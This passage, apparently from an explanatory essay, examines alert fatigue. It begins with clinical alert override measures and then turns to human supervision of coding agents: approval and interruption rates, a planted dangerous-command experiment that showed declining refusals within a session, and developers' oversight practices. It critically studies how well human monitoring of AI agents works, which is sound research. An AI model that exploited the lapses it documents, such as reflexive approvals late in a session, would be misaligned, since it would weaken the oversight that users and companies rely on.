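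Ray and colleagues propose counting a sustained fall in appropriate responses from a baseline as alert fatigue if it is statistically significant and remains after adjustment for other influences. Appropriate responses include following a good alert and overriding a bad one. They require a sustained fall because a busy season or staff shortage could lower the rate temporarily, whereas they assume that fatigue builds up as alerts accumulate.

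The measure clearly improves on the override rate because it would not count a justified override as a symptom, but it is untested. Ray and colleagues call their propositions hypothetical and say future studies should check whether such falls go together with more alerts, less relevant alerts, mental overload, distrust or desensitisation.

One likely difficulty is finding a baseline. In Boston, the override rate for allergy alerts rose by about 30 percentage points between 1995 and 2002 and by about 4 points between 2004 and 2013. A study that took 2004 as its baseline would have missed most of the change. Many hospitals have now used alerts for so long that their staff may already be fatigued.

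The rate of appropriate responses also depends on the quality of the alerts. Consider a doctor who overrides every alert without reading it. If 60% of alerts are irrelevant, 60% of this doctor's responses are appropriate. If the software gets worse and 80% become irrelevant, the doctor's rate rises to 80%. If the hospital then removes most of the irrelevant alerts, the rate will fall sharply, which looks like the onset of fatigue. A hospital can avoid this by tracking responses to relevant and irrelevant alerts separately.

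### People who supervise coding agents

Software developers now provide some of the most detailed data on how oversight changes with experience. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software for users. They can approve each action, let the agent act without asking, or interrupt it while it works.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and next stopping. Anthropic interprets these differences as a change of strategy, from checking every step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

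That is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. Someone asked to approve each action can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the default settings steer new users towards approving each action. The people who reach 750 sessions are also a select group, because most of those who disliked the agent or found it unreliable will have stopped using it.

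Interruptions are a poor measure of errors caught. Anthropic classified 32% of them as supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% as responses to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interruption counts also miss later corrections. *SWE-chat (2026)*, a study of real users' coding sessions, found that Claude Code users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and more often waited until the agent had finished to ask for corrections.

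Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate supports the explanation that staff intervened less because the agent improved. But they may also have become less attentive, and an AI model judged whether the tasks had succeeded.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission, and suggests that many are clicking by reflex. The approval rate is weak evidence of reflexive clicking. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who read everything and refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, but people may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

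The stronger evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers missed most of the planted dangers, and the decline within a session is consistent with fatigue. However, they were working in a test environment where a mistake could not damage their own projects, and people may take more care with their own code. Testers who had already answered 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, in which case differences between testers explain some of the decline. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it used the results to support replacing manual approval with an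 automatic check.

The experiment measured attention over a single session, and the figures on approval and interruption compare people with different amounts of experience. To learn whether attention declines over months of use, a company would have to plant errors repeatedly for the same users. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services (2026)* recommends tests of this kind, with the harmful action blocked before it takes effect. It also recommends recording how long people take to approve proposals, how often they edit or reject them, and the quality of a sample of their reviews.

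Approval logs also miss much of what developers do to oversee agents. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers restricted what agents could do in advance, planned the work with them, watched them and reviewed the results. Override rates don't record oversight such as blocking an agent from deleting files. Some developers also treated passing automated tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, and a log would not distinguish their approvals from those of a colleague who had read every line.
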